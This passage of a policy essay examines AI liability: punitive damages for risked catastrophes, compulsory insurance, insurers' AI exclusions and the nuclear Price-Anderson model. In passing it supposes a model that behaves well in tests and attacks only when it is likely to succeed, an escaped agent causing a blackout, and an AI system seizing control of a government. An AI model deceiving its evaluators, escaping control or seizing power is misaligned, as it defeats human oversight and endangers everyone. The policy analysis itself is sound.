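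Families may do better by suing Google. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that Google hired the startup's founders and dozens of its staff in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, weeks before Megan Garcia sued both companies. In some states, a claimant can collect the whole award from any one of the defendants who caused the harm. That defendant then has to recover the others' shares, and is unlikely to recover much from a bankrupt one. Most small developers, though, don't have a wealthy partner that claimants could sue.

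Lawsuits influenced Character.AI before it failed. After families sued, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. But the company still had something to lose when it made that change. A developer that expects to go bankrupt anyway has much less reason to spend money on avoiding future claims.

### Paying for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil proposes making developers pay for the disasters they risked, even if those disasters never happened. He starts with harms for which nobody could collect damages in practice, including human extinction, anything that stops the courts from working, and disasters that cost more than a company and its insurers could pay. Weil told AXRP that if a model killed a million people, its developer would go bankrupt with most of the damages unpaid.

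He would therefore collect the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers in a way that suggests it could have done something far worse. The developer would pay the hospital ordinary compensation, plus punitive damages based on the jury's estimate of how much uninsurable risk the developer took by releasing the agent.

In the AXRP interview, Weil imagined a system that might kill a million people, with odds of 1 in 10,000, or wipe out humanity, with odds of one in a million. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000, so the much less likely disaster dominates the calculation. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, the expected loss from the risk of extinction is

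8 billion people × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $80 billion

This figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Courts also tend to value a life somewhat lower than regulators do, partly because, as Weil pointed out, court awards usually exclude what the life was worth to the person who lost it.

The developer can pay the $80 billion only if people survive to sue it. If it is certain to have one survivable accident, the award after that accident should be $80 billion. If the chance of such an accident is only 10 percent, the award has to be ten times as large:

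$80 billion ÷ 0.10 = $800 billion

No AI company could pay that, so the scheme has the same problem it was meant to solve. A developer that could pay at most $100 billion would expect to pay only $10 billion, an eighth of the expected harm to other people. That liability might still lead it to take many precautions it would not take under existing law.

The charge would be much easier to pay if small accidents were common, because Weil would spread it over all of them. A developer that expected 1,000 accidents would pay an average of $80 million for each, which a large company could easily afford.

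#### There may be no smaller accident

Weil accepts that his scheme works badly for disasters that arrive without warning. For instance, a very capable model might behave well in every test and attack only when it was likely to succeed. Executives who expected this kind of failure would not expect to pay punitive damages before it happened.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with executives who dismiss the danger. It would help little with the risk of human extinction, because no insurer expects to receive claims afterwards. An insurer would charge for that risk only if it thought a smaller accident might come first and lead to a huge award.

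#### Developers may prevent only the small accidents

A developer could also reduce its expected damages without making a catastrophe any less likely. Suppose it can pay up to $100 billion, and it finds a filter that blocks the kind of attack that shut down the hospital. The filter cuts the chance of a survivable accident from 10 percent to 1 percent but doesn't change the chance of extinction. The developer's expected punitive damages fall from $10 billion to $1 billion, while everyone else is in almost as much danger as before.

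Weil would vary punitive damages with the kind of accident. He would ask what the developer could have done to prevent the accident, and how much the same precaution would have reduced the risk of a harm too great for any company to pay for. Accidents that a narrow filter could have prevented would carry small punitive damages. If the only good way to prevent an accident was to find out why the model attacks computers at all, the damages would be much larger.

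This is a sensible rule, but a court would need to understand the causes of accidents that no one has seen yet, and AI safety researchers disagree about those causes.

#### Juries would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe

If a jury put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10,000 rather than one in a million, the award in the example would rise from $800 billion to $80 trillion. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. He says the jury would only have to decide how much risk the developer should have seen in this system when releasing it, not how likely AI is to end the world. The accident would be evidence, though he warns juries against reading too much into one failure.

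He also thinks the scheme can work even if juries make large mistakes, as long as they are not biased in one direction, because a developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award it can expect.

Jury errors stop averaging out when some awards are too large to pay. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, which is also the most the developer could pay. If half of juries award $20 billion and half award $180 billion, the average award is right. But the developer would pay only $100 billion of the larger award, so it expects to pay $60 billion on average. For the largest risks, juries would have to be much more accurate than Weil suggests.

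#### The Constitution limits the awards

If the hospital's losses were $100 million, an award of $800 billion would be 8,000 times the compensation, far beyond the ratios the US Supreme Court normally allows. Weil would also drop the requirement of malice or recklessness.

The Supreme Court has sometimes considered harm that might have happened when reviewing punitive damages. In TXO Production v. Alliance Resources (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court said juries may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and that the potential harm it had considered earlier was harm to the person suing. The award Weil proposes would depend almost entirely on the danger to people other than the one suing.

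Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the changes he wants. With a statute, developers would know in advance what they might owe, which would answer one of the Court's complaints about huge punitive awards, but a statute couldn't remove the constitutional limit. Legislators might have more success making developers pay the state for the risks they take, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

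### Does compulsory insurance make companies safer?

A developer with $4 billion has little reason to insure itself against $10 billion of harm. If it had tested the model, a fair premium would be $100 million, but without insurance it would expect to pay only $40 million in damages. The other $60 million of the premium would mostly protect other people.

A law could require the developer to buy the insurance anyway. Whether this makes it safer depends on how much the insurer knows.

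| Insurance | Cost of releasing now | Cost of testing first | The developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $240 million | Release now |
| $10 billion of cover, with a lower premium after testing | $500 million | $300 million | Test first |
| $10 billion of cover, with the same premium either way | $500 million | $700 million | Release now |

An insurer that can check whether the developer has done the testing charges $500 million without it and $100 million with it. The developer then tests, even though it could never have paid for the disaster itself. If the insurer can't check, it has to assume the developer hasn't tested and charge $500 million either way, so testing saves the developer nothing. Compulsory insurance then pays the victims in full but prevents no accidents.

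Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance makes companies safer overall only if insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance always creates. Insurers can counter moral hazard by inspecting companies, adjusting premiums, leaving part of each loss with the company, or refusing to insure anyone who ignores a safety standard. They can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws.

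Insurance can make companies more careful only if they have a reason to be too careless without it. They may be unable to pay the damages a court would award, racing competitors, overconfident or expecting the government to rescue them. Trout finds several of these problems among frontier developers. He thinks insurance would help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent them.

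Insurers often disappoint, though. Trout lists cases in which they undercharged to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. A law that made every AI company buy a small general policy from any insurer could easily lead to the same problems, because the insurer would face many small claims and have little reason to study the rare accident that matters most.

Trout would require insurance only from the leading developers and only for catastrophes, and would steer them towards a single specialised insurer. This insurer could afford to employ experts because no rival could undercut it by skipping inspections, although monopolies normally raise prices. Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so would want them to be careful. He would forbid developers to use a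 pure captive, an insurer that is owned by one company and insures only that company, because the money would still come from the developer.

Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, although his employer didn't pay for the research. Rival developers would jointly own the insurer he prefers, and it would set their safety standards, which would also worry the critics of coordinated pacing. An independent board or a government inspector could reduce that danger.

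### What insurers refuse to cover

Developers may not be able to buy enough insurance for harm this large. Weil told AXRP that the largest policies now cover about $10 billion, or roughly 1,000 deaths at the value regulators place on a life. He would start by treating harm above that amount as uninsurable, and would raise the limit for a developer that could buy more coverage.

AI developers seem to have far less cover than that. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insured itself against new AI risks for up to $300 million, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 3 percent of the disaster in the example.

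Some insurers have been trying to avoid AI claims. In 2025 AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked American state regulators to approve policy wording that would exclude such claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the wording. Verisk, which writes standard policies for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts them can refuse to pay when, for example, a business's chatbot gives a customer harmful advice. Because the exclusions are optional, cover varies widely between businesses.

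Cyber insurance policies often exclude the largest disasters too. Many don't cover failures of the power grid or the telephone network. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has also required its insurers to exclude government-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. If an escaped agent caused a national blackout, its victims might get nothing from their own insurance or the developer's.

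Insurers have good commercial reasons for this. They can predict car crash claims because crashes are common and one in Ohio doesn't cause another in Texas. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

Weil wants insurers to be able to keep dangerous models off the market by refusing to cover them. But insurers also refuse when they don't know how large a risk is, so a strict insurance requirement could stop safe models along with dangerous ones. Sacks and others who oppose pre-release approval would have little reason to prefer such a requirement.

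### How the United States insures nuclear power

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only a fraction of what a reactor accident might cost, and companies didn't want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and capped what they could owe. In 2024 Congress extended the system until 2065.

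A nuclear operator now has to buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and the law leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. After a serious release of radiation, operators also give up most of their usual defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

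The shared layer of nuclear insurance gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect its members' reactors. A mutual insurer for AI could create similar pressure, but far fewer companies would share the cost. If five frontier developers each promised $166 million, the total would be only $830 million. To match the nuclear fund, each would have to promise more than $3 billion.

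Even $16 billion may be far too little. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly $190 billion, nearly 12 times the American fund. Japan puts no limit on what a nuclear operator can owe, but the company that ran Fukushima still could not pay, and the government had to keep it in business. If AI executives expect a similar rescue, they have even less reason to fear a disaster.

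A cap on liability weakens the incentive to be careful, just as a lack of money does. If the developer in the example could owe no more than $1 billion, testing would save it only $40 million in expected damages. Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful, including the cost of losing a reactor. No American company may run a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors can order it to shut down. Price-Anderson is a useful model for compensating people after an AI disaster, but it offers little support for replacing approval with liability, because the nuclear industry has always had both.

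### When nobody is left to sue

A developer that destroyed the world would also destroy itself, which gives it some reason to be careful even without the law. But its own loss would be very small compared with the harm to other people. If a company is worth $1.25 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything costs its shareholders $1.25 million on average, while the same chance costs the world as a whole $80 billion. A company that considered only its shareholders' money would refuse to spend $2 million to remove the risk, even though the world would gain 40,000 times that amount. Most executives also want themselves and their families to live, so they would probably spend more. They might still take the risk if they thought a less careful rival would take it anyway.

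Even a disaster that leaves survivors could make it impossible to hold the developer legally responsible. After a pandemic that killed a large part of the population, the surviving courts might have more urgent work than a claim for damages. If a developer or its AI system had gained control of a government, it could ignore the court's judgment. Prosecution fails in these cases too, because a prison sentence also needs a working court and someone to enforce it.

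After an irreversible catastrophe, there may be no developer to sue, no one to bring the case and no court to hear it. Officials who act in advance can refuse permission, order more tests or stop a training run before the harm happens. They might still misjudge the danger, and either approve a model that later causes a catastrophe or hold back one that would have saved lives.
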